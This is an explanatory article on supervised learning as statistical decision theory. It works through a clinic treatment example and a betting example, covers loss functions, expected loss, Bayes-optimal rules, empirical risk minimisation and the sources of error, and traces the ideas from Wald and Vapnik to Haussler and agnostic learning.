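# Supervised learning as statistical decision theory: inputs, outcomes, loss functions, hypothesis spaces and expected loss

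## What does it mean to treat learning as a decision problem?

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning that works from examples with known answers. For example, a hospital has old test results with the correct diagnoses, and an estate agent has descriptions of houses with their sale prices. A learner, usually a computer program, has to use such records to produce a rule for cases not in the records.

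Treating learning as a decision problem means applying the older subject of statistical decision theory, which studies how to choose an action when the facts are uncertain and the loss from each action depends on them. The learner's rule chooses an action in every new case, each action has a loss, and the aim is to find the rule with the lowest average loss over future cases. Vladimir Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, described learning as choosing the function with the smallest expected loss from a given set. The computer scientist David Haussler made the idea general enough to cover diagnosis, betting and estimating probabilities. It is still the usual starting point. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025), for example, introduces learning in general as an optimisation that can be thought of as minimising expected loss.

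### The parts of the problem

Suppose a clinic tests its patients for a disease. After each positive or negative result, the clinic must decide whether to treat the patient before anyone knows whether the patient is ill.

The test result is the **input**, x, which the learner receives before it acts. The set of all possible inputs is X. In the clinic, X is {positive, negative}, but an input can also be an X-ray image or a list of a thousand measurements. The **outcome**, y, is what turns out to be true for that input, and the set Y of possible outcomes is {ill, healthy}. The **action**, a, is what the learner outputs in response to the input. Here the set A of possible actions is {treat, do not treat}.

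A **loss function** l(y, a) assigns a number to each pair of outcome y and action a, with larger numbers for worse results. For the clinic, treating a healthy person has a loss of 1, leaving an ill person untreated has a loss of 10, and the other two pairs have a loss of 0. Doubling all the losses would not change which of two rules is better, but changing the ratio between them could. The ratio here means that the clinic considers one missed patient as bad as ten needless treatments. Someone has to choose this ratio, because the mathematics doesn't determine it, and a clinic with a more dangerous treatment would choose a different one.

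A **decision rule**, or hypothesis, is a function h that assigns an action to every input. With two inputs and two actions, there are four possible rules: treat nobody, treat everybody, treat only the positives, or treat only the negatives. The **hypothesis space** H is the fixed set of rules from which the learner must choose, and it may contain all four or only some of them. For a neural network with a fixed layout, H consists of all the functions the network can compute as its weights, which are adjustable numbers, vary.

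The last part is a joint probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), which fixes how often each input occurs and how often each outcome goes with that input. For the clinic, suppose the test is positive for 20% of patients, 40% of the positives are ill, and 5% of the negatives are ill. We assume that the patients in the clinic's records and next year's patients are all drawn independently from P. This assumption justifies using the records to predict outcomes for next year's patients.

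### Why an outcome is not an action

Haussler's example of betting at the races makes a better case for keeping outcomes Y and actions A separate than the clinic does, because the clinic's actions match its outcomes so closely (treat the ill, leave the healthy alone). In the betting example, the input is a race, and the outcome is which horses finish first, second and third. The action is a bet, or the decision not to bet. The loss is the money the bet loses given that outcome, with winnings counted as negative losses.

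In a horse race, the action is a bet and the outcome is a finishing order, so the two can't be compared for equality. The bet also need not be a forecast of the winner. Suppose the favourite wins 60% of the time and brings a profit of 0.50 on a stake of 1, while an outsider wins 10% of the time and brings a profit of 12. The expected loss is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.10 for a bet on the favourite, 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.30 (a gain) for a bet on the outsider, and 0 for not betting. The best action is to bet on the outsider, even though it will probably lose. At these odds, a learner that could only pick the likeliest winner would lose money over time.

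The bet in this example does not change the race, so once the result is in, anyone who knows the odds can work out what every possible bet would have lost, including bets that nobody placed. For the same reason, a single training example is enough to score every rule in H, and it needs to hold only an input and an outcome, with no record of what anyone did at the time. The clinic fits this pattern as long as "ill" means ill on the day of the test. If the outcome were the patient's health a month later, the treatment would affect it, and we could no longer tell from an untreated patient's record what treatment would have achieved.

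### The expected loss of a rule

The **expected loss** of a rule h is its average loss over new examples from P:

R(h) = E[l(y, h(x))]

Here h(x) is the action that the rule assigns to input x, and E is the average over pairs (x, y) drawn from P. Statisticians call this quantity the risk of the rule.

Out of 1,000 patients at the clinic, 200 test positive, of whom 80 are ill, and 800 test negative, of whom 40 are ill. Each ill patient left untreated adds a loss of 10, and each healthy patient treated adds a loss of 1. Treating nobody leaves 120 ill patients untreated, for a total loss of 1,200, or 1.20 per patient. Treating everybody means treating 880 healthy patients, for a total loss of 880, or 0.88 per patient. Treating only those who test positive results in 120 needless treatments and 40 untreated ill patients, for a total loss of 120 + 400 = 520, or 0.52 per patient. Treating only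 those who test negative results in 760 needless treatments and 80 untreated ill patients, for a total loss of 760 + 800 = 1,560, or 1.56 per patient.

| Rule | Share of the loss from positives | Share of the loss from negatives | Expected loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Treat everybody | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Treat positives only | 0.12 | 0.40 | **0.52** |
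| Treat negatives only | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.56 |

The loss of 0.52 is an average over patients, each of whom has a loss of 0, 1 or 10. Even the best rule leaves 40 ill people in every thousand untreated, because finding them would mean also treating 760 healthy people, which would raise the average loss under this loss function.

### Finding the best rule one input at a time

Each of the middle columns in the table contains only two different numbers. The loss from positives is 0.12 if the clinic treats them and 0.80 if it does not, whatever it does with the negatives. The clinic can therefore choose an action for each test result separately instead of comparing whole rules. For a positive patient, treatment has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and no treatment has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4. For a negative patient, the expected losses are 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 with treatment and 0.05 × 10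 = 0.5 without. Treating only the positives therefore gives the smallest expected loss. Weighting the smaller expected loss for each test result by how often that result occurs gives a total of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52, as before.

The same thing works for any number of inputs. The expected loss of a rule is a weighted sum, with one term for each input:

R(h) = Σ P(x) · E[l(y, h(x)) | x]

The bar means "for cases with this x". Each term depends only on the action that h assigns to that input. If the learner can choose the action for each input independently, it can minimize the sum by minimizing each term separately. The resulting rule is the **Bayes-optimal rule**, which has the smallest expected loss among all possible rules, whether or not it lies in H.

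Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht prove this for two outcomes and two actions in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). They point out that the search looks hopeless at first, since with inputs such as real numbers there are infinitely many separate choices to make. The argument above removes the difficulty, because each choice is a small problem on its own. In the clinic's terms, their result is that treatment is the better action when

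P(ill | x) ≥ [l(healthy, treat) − l(healthy, do not treat)] / [l(ill, do not treat) − l(ill, treat)] × P(healthy | x)

The fraction is the extra loss from treating a healthy person divided by the extra loss from missing an ill one. For the clinic it is 1/10. The clinic should treat a patient who tests positive, since the 0.40 chance of being ill is more than a tenth of the 0.60 chance of being healthy. It should not treat a patient who tests negative, since 0.05 is less than a tenth of 0.95. Equivalently, it should treat anyone whose chance of being ill is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. It therefore treats patients who test positive even though 60% of them are healthy because, as in the racing example, the most likely outcome does not by itself determine the best action.

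### What the learner knows and what it does not

All of this arithmetic used the percentages in P, which a real clinic would not have. The learner knows the possible inputs, outcomes and actions, the loss function, and the hypothesis space. It also has a sample, a list of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) from P. It does not know P, and in Vapnik's statement of the problem the sample is its only information about P. So it cannot compute the expected loss of any rule or derive the Bayes-optimal rule.

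What it can compute is the **empirical loss**, the average loss of a rule on the training examples:

Rₙ(h) = (1/n) Σ l(yᵢ, h(xᵢ))

**Empirical risk minimisation** (ERM) means choosing the rule in H with the smallest empirical loss. Vapnik notes that ERM includes least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, and maximum likelihood, which picks the probability model that makes the observed data most probable.

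Suppose the clinic has records of 20 patients. Four tested positive, one of whom was ill, and the 16 who tested negative were all healthy. Treating nobody would have missed one ill patient, so its empirical loss is 10/20 = 0.50. Treating everybody would have meant 19 needless treatments, for a loss of 19/20 = 0.95. The loss is 3/20 = 0.15 for treating only the positives and 26/20 = 1.30 for treating only the negatives. If H contains all four rules, ERM picks "treat positives only", which happens to be the Bayes-optimal rule.

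The estimate of its loss is far too low, though, at 0.15 on the sample against 0.52 on new patients. ERM can still pick the best rule in H despite such errors, as long as they do not change which rule has the lowest loss. Whether they change it depends on the sample size and on H. For large hypothesis spaces, the usual guarantee is uniform convergence, which means that empirical loss is close to expected loss for every rule in H at once.

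### Three sources of loss

Now suppose that the clinic's computer system cannot make treatment depend on the test result. H then contains only two constant rules, treat nobody and treat everybody. The better of them has an expected loss of 0.88, while the Bayes-optimal rule, which is no longer in H, has 0.52. Restricting H therefore adds 0.36 to the lowest achievable expected loss. More records would not reduce this difference, because even a clinic that knew P exactly could not do better than 0.88 with these two rules.

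Choosing an action for each input separately also fails here, because a constant rule that treats the positives must also treat the negatives. A straight line is less restrictive, but moving it up to fit one point also moves it at other points, so the learner has to weigh gains at some inputs against losses at others.

The clinic also has to choose between the constant rules without knowing P. On the same 20 records, treating nobody has an empirical loss of 0.50 and treating everybody has 0.95, so ERM over this smaller H picks "treat nobody". That rule's expected loss is 1.20. The sample contained only one ill patient, where two or three would be typical, but a random group of 20 patients from P includes at most one ill person about 29% of the time.

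The clinic's expected loss of 1.20 therefore has three parts:

1.20 = 0.52 + 0.36 + 0.32

The 0.52 is the loss of the Bayes-optimal rule. The 0.36 is the **approximation error**, which comes from the choice of H. The 0.32 is the **estimation error**, which comes from having only a sample, and it equals the loss of the rule that ERM picked (1.20) minus the loss of the best rule in H (0.88). *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024) writes a model's expected loss as the sum of these three terms. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) uses the same sum for a different-looking problem, in which a neural network takes a batch of observations as input and estimates the parameters of the distribution that produced them.

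The names vary between authors. What is here the estimation error appears in the work on neural estimators as "generalization error", and that work goes on to split it into three further pieces. The clinic's figures show how the split works:

- The rule that ERM picked has an expected loss of 1.20 and an empirical loss of 0.50, a gap of 0.70.
- On the sample, that rule beats the best rule in H by 0.50 − 0.95 = −0.45. This number can never be positive, since ERM by definition picks the rule with the smallest empirical loss.
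- The best rule in H has an empirical loss of 0.95 and an expected loss of 0.88, a gap of 0.07.

Together these make 0.70 − 0.45 + 0.07 = 0.32. The 0.07 is ordinary sampling error for one fixed rule, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of records grows. The 0.70 is harder to control because it concerns a rule that was chosen for doing well on this sample. A lucky fit to the sample makes a rule more likely to be chosen, and the more rules H contains, the more likely it is that at least one of them gets lucky.

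More records reduce the estimation error, at least in a problem this simple. Suppose the clinic can again choose among all four rules. With sixteen negatives, ERM will wrongly treat them if two or more are ill, which has a probability of about 19%. With 160 negatives, it makes the same mistake only if 15 or more are ill, and the probability falls to about 1.5%. When the mistake leads the clinic to treat everybody, it loses 0.36 per patient compared with the best rule. The clinic used the same rule and lost the same amount when H contained only constant rules and the clinic knew P, but here more data would have helped.

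Restricting H helps when there are many possible rules, even though the clinic did better with four rules than with two. The number of rules grows quickly with the number of tests. With ten yes-or-no tests instead of one, there are 1,024 possible inputs and 2 to the power of 1,024 rules, a number with 309 digits. Twenty patients can cover at most 20 of those inputs. For the others, every action fits the records equally well, so ERM over the full set of rules has no basis for choosing. A restricted H links the actions for different inputs, so one patient's outcome bears on the treatment of another with slightly different test results. The restriction also introduces some approximation error. The size of that error depends on how well the restriction suits the disease, which the clinic may not know in advance.

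For large neural networks the approximation error can be small. *Machine Learning* notes that in the idealised limit of infinitely many weights such networks are often universal approximators, meaning that they can come as close as one likes to any function. But nobody can compute the empirical loss of every rule that a network with a billion weights can represent. Training instead adjusts the weights step by step, and it may stop at a rule whose empirical loss is not the smallest in H. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey, therefore adds an optimisation error, which is the gap between the empirical loss of the rule that training returns and the smallest empirical loss possible in H. This error is zero in the clinic, which can compute all four empirical losses and take the lowest.

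The loss that remains even under the Bayes-optimal rule, 0.52 in the clinic, is often called irreducible error. It is irreducible only for a given set of inputs, and a better test would lower it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the example of predicting the sex of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from the number of rings on the shell. The rule with the fewest errors predicts male for up to eight rings and female for nine or more, but it still makes many mistakes because males and females have similar numbers of rings. Measuring the length of the shell too would give a new X and a new Bayes-optimal rule, which would be at least as good as the old one.

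Conversely, if the clinic had never bought the test, it could not tell patients apart, only constant rules would be possible, and 0.88 would be the Bayes-optimal loss. The 0.36 counts as approximation error only because the clinic has the test result but cannot use it. Either way, using the test is worth 0.36 per patient, so if each test cost more than that, the clinic would do better to treat everybody without testing.

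Part of the loss is beyond the learner's control, so **excess loss**, the expected loss of a rule minus that of a stated benchmark, is often more informative. The clinic's rule "treat nobody" has an excess loss of 0.32 against the best constant rule and 0.68 against the Bayes-optimal rule, so the benchmark has to be named every time. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* uses the Bayes-optimal benchmark for models that learn several tasks at once. It argues that a task with many wrong labels will show a high loss however well the model does, so plain expected loss is a poor measure of how much the model still has to learn there. The argument is sound, but the benchmark depends on P, so in practice the learner can only estimate it.

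## Where did the framework come from, and how do Vapnik's and Haussler's versions differ?

Abraham Wald, a mathematician who moved from Vienna to the United States in 1938, brought loss and risk functions into statistics. Vapnik came to the same quantities in the 1960s while working on pattern recognition in Moscow. Haussler came to them in the late 1980s through theoretical computer science in California, and could build on Vapnik's work.

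### Wald's decision problem

By 1938 statisticians had a theory of estimation, for making the best guess at an unknown quantity such as the share of a population that has a disease. They also had a theory of hypothesis testing, for deciding whether to accept or reject a claim such as "at most 10% of the population has the disease". Both are decisions under uncertainty, and according to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008), Wald was the first to treat them formally that way. He did so in a 1939 paper. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds that the paper already contained all the main concepts of decision theory, including loss and risk, though not always under those names.

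In Wald's problem, a statistician sees a sample from an unknown distribution F and makes a decision d. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, describes a weight function, which we can write W(F, d), as the loss the statistician suffers for making decision d when F is the true distribution. In estimation, d is a number, and the loss could be its squared distance from the true value. In testing, d is "accept" or "reject", and the loss could be 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. For example, if 12% of a population has a disease, an estimate of 10% has a loss of 0.02² = 0.0004, and accepting the claim that at most 10% has it has a loss of 1.

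Wald's earlier theory required the loss to change smoothly as the distribution F changes. This rules out a loss that is 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. For example, accepting the claim that a mean is exactly zero is correct when the mean is zero and wrong when it is 0.001, so the loss jumps from 0 to 1. The 1949 paper removed the requirement.

A decision function assigns a decision to every possible sample. Its risk under F is the average of W over the samples that F could produce. This risk usually depends on F, so one decision function may do better than another under some distributions and worse under others. Wald considered two ways to choose between them. A **Bayes solution** minimises the average risk across the possible F, weighted by their prior probabilities. A **minimax solution** minimises the largest risk across all possible F. Wald used theorems about two-person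 games in which one player's gain is the other's loss to prove that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions.

Wald's loss W(F, d) compares a decision d with a whole distribution F and doesn't involve a new patient, unlike the clinic's loss l(y, a), which compares one action with one outcome. Haussler later used both kinds of loss, with one built on the other.

### From a list of rules to Vapnik's general setting

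Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began working together in 1962 at what is now the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (2015) describes their first problem, which did not involve probability. A teacher sorts objects into two classes using one of N known rules, and the machine crosses out every rule that disagrees with the teacher. They hoped that about log N well-chosen examples would always leave only the teacher's rule.

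A simple case ruled this out. Suppose there are N − 1 objects and N rules. Each of the first N − 1 rules puts a different object in class I and everything else in class II, and the last rule puts everything in class II. If the teacher uses the last rule, each object eliminates only one rival, so the machine has to see all N − 1 objects.

In March 1963 they changed the problem so that the objects came independently from an unknown distribution and the machine could finish with any rule with a small enough probability of error. A number of examples proportional to log N was then enough, though the teacher's rule still had to be on the machine's list.

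Chervonenkis credits W. H. Highleyman with first treating learning as the minimisation of empirical risk, in 1962, but calls his justification "wild". Highleyman reasoned that the empirical loss of any fixed rule approaches its expected loss, so minimising empirical loss must eventually minimise expected loss too. But ERM picks its rule after seeing the sample, and that rule's empirical loss can be far too low, as it was at the clinic. His argument also needed uniform convergence. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had draft results on it in July 1966, announced them in 1968, and gave the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971).

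Not everyone considered this work statistics. Gammerman and Vovk (2015), in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, recount that the 1968 announcement first went to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave it to Boris Gnedenko to read. Gnedenko told Vapnik and Chervonenkis that statistics was what he, Kolmogorov and their students did. The note eventually appeared under "Cybernetics" instead of "Probability theory". Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, says the note contains the true beginnings of statistical learning theory.

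Vapnik saw the new approach as a break with the statistics of R. A. Fisher. In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1999) says that Fisher's approach required the statistician to know almost everything about the relationship under study, leaving only a finite number of parameters to estimate. For example, a statistician following Fisher might assume that price is a straight-line function of floor area and then estimate the slope and intercept. The new approach required the statistician to know only some general properties of the relationship.

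Vapnik's mature version has three components, which he set out in the 1991 paper on risk minimisation and repeated in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999). A generator draws inputs x independently from a fixed, unknown distribution P(x). A supervisor returns an outcome y for each x according to a conditional distribution P(y|x), which is also fixed and unknown. A learning machine can implement a set of functions f(x, α), where each α labels one function. At the clinic, the generator is the stream of patients with their test results, the supervisor is whatever establishes who was really ill, and each α labels one of the four treatment rules. The supervisor can give different outcomes for the same input, and a supervisor that follows a fixed function y = f(x) is a special case.

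Vapnik then wrote the problem in an even more general form. In Vapnik's lecture slides, the goal is to choose the α that minimises

R(α) = ∫ Q(z, α) dP(z)

when P is unknown and the learner has only a sample z₁, …, zₙ. Here z is one whole observation, and Q(z, α) is the loss of the function labelled α on that observation. The integral averages this loss over everything P could produce. If z is a pair (x, y) and Q(z, α) is the loss of f(x, α) when the outcome is y, then R(α) is the expected loss from the previous section.

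Vapnik claims that the main learning problems differ only in Q. For pattern recognition, Q is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a correct one. For regression, the prediction of a number, Q is the squared error. For density estimation, the learner sees only inputs x, without outcomes, and has to find the distribution they came from. Here z is x, each α labels a candidate density p(x, α), and Q is −ln p(x, α), which is large when the candidate density is low at an observed x.

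For example, suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A candidate that gives heads a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61. The expected loss is 0.69 for a candidate that gives heads 0.5, and 0.76 for one that gives it 0.9. The true distribution has the smallest expected loss, so minimising expected loss is also a search for the true distribution.

With the general form, a theorem about Q has to be proved only once to hold for every problem that meets its conditions. Density estimation doesn't always meet them, because many of the theorems require a bounded loss and −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Haussler kept the loss bounded by allowing only densities that stay between two positive constants.

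### Valiant's model and Haussler's objections

Learning theory developed differently in the United States. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, looked for classes of concepts that a machine could learn in a feasible number of steps. A concept here, such as "has feathers and lays eggs", is a yes-or-no function of true-or-false variables. The learner receives positive examples drawn at random from an arbitrary, unknown distribution. It may also be able to ask an oracle, such as a human expert, whether a given case is an example of the concept.

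Valiant called a class of concepts learnable if one algorithm works for every concept in the class and every distribution. With high probability, the algorithm has to output a program that never accepts a negative example and rejects only a small fraction of the positive ones. It also has to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size and the required accuracy. Later versions allow errors in both directions and require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's rule has an error probability of at most ε. This is called the **probably approximately correct**, or PAC, criterion.

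In the problem Vapnik and Chervonenkis posed in 1963, as in Valiant's, the true rule was on the list, the examples were random, and the learner had to reach a small error with high probability. Valiant added a limit on computing time, which excludes many functions. If a cipher is secure, a spy who sees many messages with their encodings still can't work out how to encode the next one. The encoding function is easy to compute but impossible to learn efficiently, so if secure ciphers exist, some simple functions are not learnable in Valiant's sense.

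Haussler thought the PAC model had done an admirable job of bringing theorists and practitioners together, but he listed three ways in which it did not fit the practitioners' problems:

- **It covers only functions with the values 0 and 1.** Practitioners also want to predict prices, lists of numbers, or one of many classes.
- **It presumes a target function that fixes the outcome for every input.** At the clinic, some patients who test positive are ill and others are not, so no function of the test result always gives the right diagnosis. Theorists had added models of noise to the PAC setting, but these did not satisfy everyone.
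- **It leaves out unsupervised learning**, in which the examples have no outcomes and the learner tries to approximate the distribution that produced them.

None of these objections applies to Vapnik's setting, which already allowed real-valued outcomes, a supervisor who could answer at random, and density estimation. Haussler said that his extension built on the work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis and of the statistician David Pollard. He also cited Vapnik's 1989 paper *Inductive Principles of the Search for Empirical Dependences*, which proposes minimising expected risk as a model for as broad a class of inductive problems as possible. So Haussler addressed the PAC model's shortcomings largely by bringing in a framework that statisticians and Soviet cyberneticists already had. He added a separate set of actions, an explicit class of possible distributions, and a second loss function for the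 learning method.

### Haussler's actions and states of nature

Haussler's first draft dates from September 1989. He published a conference version, *Decision Theoretic Generalizations of the PAC Learning Model*, in 1990 and the full paper in 1992.

Vapnik described the loss as a discrepancy between the supervisor's response and the machine's response, which suggests that the two responses are the same kind of thing. Haussler's actions need not resemble the outcomes, as with the bets at the races. In another of his examples, the action is a doctor's list of probabilities for a patient, with 55% for disease 1, 5% for disease 2 and 40% for no disease, while the outcome is just one of those three states.

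This adds little mathematically, since every problem in Haussler's form is also a problem in Vapnik's. In Vapnik's Q(z, α), z can be a race and α can label a betting strategy. But Haussler's notation shows the input, the outcome and the action separately, which Q alone doesn't. The argument that finds the Bayes-optimal rule one input at a time needs all three.

Density estimation fits Haussler's notation less well. He gives the outcome set a single element, which can then be ignored. The action h(x) is the density that the rule assigns to x, and the loss is −log h(x). If the learner could choose each action separately, it would make every density as large as possible. Only the hypothesis space prevents this, because each of its members must be a proper density, with a total of 1 over all inputs.

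Gammerman and Vovk describe an early problem that Vapnik and Chervonenkis also worked on, in which the learner chooses actions. At a chemical plant, an experienced operator sets the temperature and pressure for each batch of raw material, and a reward function measures how good that choice is. The learner watches for a while, then begins to replace the operator's settings with its own. It sees the reward only for the settings it uses. Haussler's version excludes this case because he assumes that the action does not affect the outcome and the learner always sees the outcome. He noted that weaker assumptions would bring in reinforcement learning, in which a learner discovers by trial and error which actions bring rewards, but he did not pursue it.

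Haussler also specified a class of distributions that might generate the examples, which he called the possible states of nature. He usually let it contain every distribution on pairs (x, y), so that his results would hold whatever the true one was. A smaller class can express an assumption. Under the PAC model's assumption about the target, for example, the class contains only distributions in which y is a fixed yes-or-no function of x from a given set. A statistician could instead admit only distributions in which y is a linear function of x plus Gaussian noise.

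Both versions take the loss function as given. Vapnik (2020) listed four questions whose answers would complete learning theory, including how to choose the loss and the set of functions, and offered answers for pattern recognition.

### A loss for the learning method

A learning method turns a training sample into a decision rule, so choosing a rule is itself a decision made under uncertainty. Haussler therefore applied decision theory a second time. He introduced a **regret function** L(P, h), a non-negative number that measures how bad it is to have produced the rule h when P is the true distribution. He called the average of L over training samples of size n drawn from P the "big L" risk of the method.

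This second level has the same structure as Wald's original problem. The learner's rule h takes the place of Wald's decision d, P takes the place of F, and the learning method is a decision function in Wald's sense.

| Problem | What is visible | What to choose | Loss | Average over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's problem | A sample from F | A decision d | W(F, d) | Samples from F |
| Haussler, one new case | An input x | An action a | l(y, a) | New examples from P |
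| Haussler, the learning method | A training sample from P | A rule h | L(P, h) | Training samples from P |

One choice of L gives the PAC criterion. For a small number ε, L is 1 if the expected loss of h exceeds that of the best rule in H by more than ε, and 0 otherwise. Because L is always 0 or 1, its average, the big L risk, is the probability that the method returns a rule more than ε worse than the best. In the PAC model, the loss l is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the target function is in H, so the best rule in H has an expected loss of zero. Requiring the big L risk to be at most δ then means that the error probability of the learner's rule may exceed ε with probability at most δ, which is the PAC criterion.

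For the clinic with only the two constant rules and 20 records, ERM picks the worse rule about 29% of the time, and each time it does, the excess loss is 0.32. Since that exceeds ε = 0.1, the big L risk is 0.29. Haussler also considered using the excess loss as the regret, which gives 0.29 × 0.32, or about 0.09. Unlike the first measure, this one takes into account how much worse the chosen rule is.

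Haussler stated his main results with a relative measure of distance. The distance between two expected losses r and s is |r − s| / (ν + r + s), where ν is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero when both losses are near zero. With ν = 0.01, the distance between losses of 0.02 and 0.01 is 0.25, while the distance between 0.52 and 0.51 is just under 0.01. Both pairs differ by 0.01, but in the first pair one loss is twice the other.

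### The worst case or an average

The big L risk still depends on P, so Haussler faced the same choice as Wald. He could judge a method by its worst result over all possible distributions, or by its average result after assigning the distributions prior probabilities.

The same method can fare quite differently under the two criteria. In the example with the constant rules, 20 records and ε = 0.1, only the share of ill patients matters, since the rules ignore the test. If 12% of patients are ill, ERM fails 29% of the time, and if 20% are ill, it fails 7% of the time. A Bayesian who thinks these two shares equally likely and rules out all others would put the probability of failure at 18%. The worst case over all possible shares is almost 50%, which occurs when just under 8.2% of patients are ill. "Treat nobody" is then the better rule, but ERM chooses "treat everybody" if at least two of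 the 20 patients are ill.

The difference also affects how much data the clinic needs. If 12% of patients are ill, 400 records are enough to bring the probability of failure below 5%. Guaranteeing this for every possible share of ill patients takes about 3,000.

Haussler chose the worst-case criterion. In his definition, a method solves a learning problem if, for every regret function in the chosen family and every δ, some finite sample size keeps the big L risk at or below δ for all possible distributions at once. He chose this criterion because he had set out to generalise the PAC model, which uses the worst case, and because it made his results easiest to illustrate. He did not argue that it was the better criterion, and wrote that the question had no clear-cut answer and led into a long-standing dispute among statisticians. The worst-case criterion does not require anyone to supply a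 prior, but a clinic that uses it despite having good information about its patients may collect far more records than it needs.

### Learning without a target function

In Haussler's version, the learner has to come close to the best rule in H, however bad that rule is. This goal makes sense even when every rule makes errors, so the target function is no longer needed.

Kearns and Schapire had taken an intermediate step in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, which studied concepts for which the same input is sometimes a positive example and sometimes a negative one. They gave the example of weather prediction, where the measurements may not determine whether it will rain. The target is then a function that gives the probability of a positive outcome for each input, and the learner still assumes that this function belongs to a known class.

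In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) named the more radical approach **agnostic learning**. The designer of the algorithm makes virtually no assumptions about the target and gives up the belief that nature has a simple explanation. They describe their model as quite similar to Haussler's, except that they separate the rules the learner may output from those it must compete with, which they call the touchstone class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a rule whose expected loss is within ε of that of the best rule in the touchstone class.

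The separation matters because finding a good rule can be easier when the learner may express it in a richer form. Researchers already knew that in the PAC model a learner can efficiently learn a concept made of a few alternatives, such as "(A and B) or (C and D)", if it may output a more expressive kind of formula. With a separate touchstone class, the learner can use the richer formulas while the standard it must meet stays the same.

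Haussler had asked only how many examples a learner needs, and his learning methods did not have to be computable. Kearns and colleagues reintroduced Valiant's limit on running time and proved that efficient agnostic learning of yes-or-no functions is at least as hard as efficient PAC learning when an adversary can corrupt a small share of the examples, which was known to be possible only for very limited classes of functions. They also found evidence that even conjunctions, simple rules such as "fever and cough and no rash", are hard to learn efficiently in the agnostic setting. An agnostic learner can't discard a conjunction for making a single mistake, as a PAC learner can. It has to find the one with the fewest mistakes, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of symptoms.

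## How is a classification problem put into this form?

In a classification problem, the outcome is one of a fixed list of classes, such as ill or healthy, or the digits 0 to 9. The action is usually a guess at the class, so the sets A and Y are the same. The remaining step is to choose a loss for every pair of true class and guess. In the clinic example, two reasonable choices of loss lead to different rules.

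### Counting errors

The simplest loss function is **0-1 loss**, which is 0 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one. Its average is the frequency of errors, so a rule's expected loss is its probability of error, as in Vapnik's version of pattern recognition. A classifier's accuracy, the figure most people quote, is 1 minus its average 0-1 loss.

For input x, the guess a is wrong with probability 1 − P(a | x), which is smallest for the class with the largest P(a | x). The Bayes-optimal rule for this loss therefore picks the most likely class for every input, and is called the **Bayes classifier**. It can still be wrong often. If a blurred digit is a 4 with probability 0.5, a 9 with 0.4 and a 7 with 0.1, the Bayes classifier picks 4 and is wrong half the time.

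At the clinic, we can treat the decision to give treatment as the guess "ill" and the decision not to as the guess "healthy". The table compares 0-1 loss with the clinic's original loss, which makes leaving one ill patient untreated as bad as giving ten needless treatments.

| Rule | Needless treatments per 1,000 patients | Missed patients per 1,000 | Expected 0-1 loss | Expected loss at 10 to 1 |
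|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 120 | **0.12** | 1.20 |
| Treat everybody | 880 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Treat positives only | 120 | 40 | 0.16 | **0.52** |
| Treat negatives only | 760 | 80 | 0.84 | 1.56 |

If we keep the same patients and test but switch to 0-1 loss, the best rule is to treat nobody, because even a patient who tests positive is more likely to be healthy than ill. Treating nobody is right for 88% of patients and treating only the positives is right for 84%, so a clinic that chose its rule by accuracy would miss every ill patient. ERM on the 20 records from the first section would also choose to treat nobody, since that rule makes one error there and treating only the positives makes three.

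### Functions without noise

The PAC model is the special case of 0-1 loss in which a target function f in H determines every outcome, so the lowest expected loss in H is zero. All of the learner's expected loss is then estimation error. Since f fits every possible sample perfectly, ERM always reaches an empirical loss of zero, but other rules in H may fit the sample just as well and be wrong on new inputs.

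The condition that f belongs to H is essential. Suppose the target is "fever or cough", the four combinations of these symptoms are equally common, and H contains only conjunctions, such as "fever" and "fever and cough". The rule "fever" is wrong for patients who have only a cough, and no other conjunction does better. The lowest loss in H is 0.25, even though the outcomes contain no noise.

### When one error is worse than the other

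The clinic's condition for treating a patient can be written as a threshold for any problem with two classes. Let c_FP be the extra loss from a false positive, such as treating a healthy patient, and c_FN the extra loss from a false negative, such as missing an ill one. If a patient is ill with probability p, treatment is better when (1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN, which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

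With the clinic's losses of 1 and 10, the threshold is 1/11, as before. With equal losses, it is 1/2, which gives the Bayes classifier's rule for two classes.

Only the ratio of the two losses affects the threshold, and the clinic may need only a rough estimate of it. Patients who test positive have a 40% chance of being ill, so treating them has the lower expected loss if missing an ill patient is more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless treatment. Patients who test negative have a 5% chance, so for them the ratio must exceed 19. Any ratio between 1.5 and 19 therefore gives the same rule, which is to treat only the patients who test positive. Doctors don't need to settle whether the ratio is 5 or 15, though the difference could matter if a new test gave patients other probabilities.

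### More than two classes

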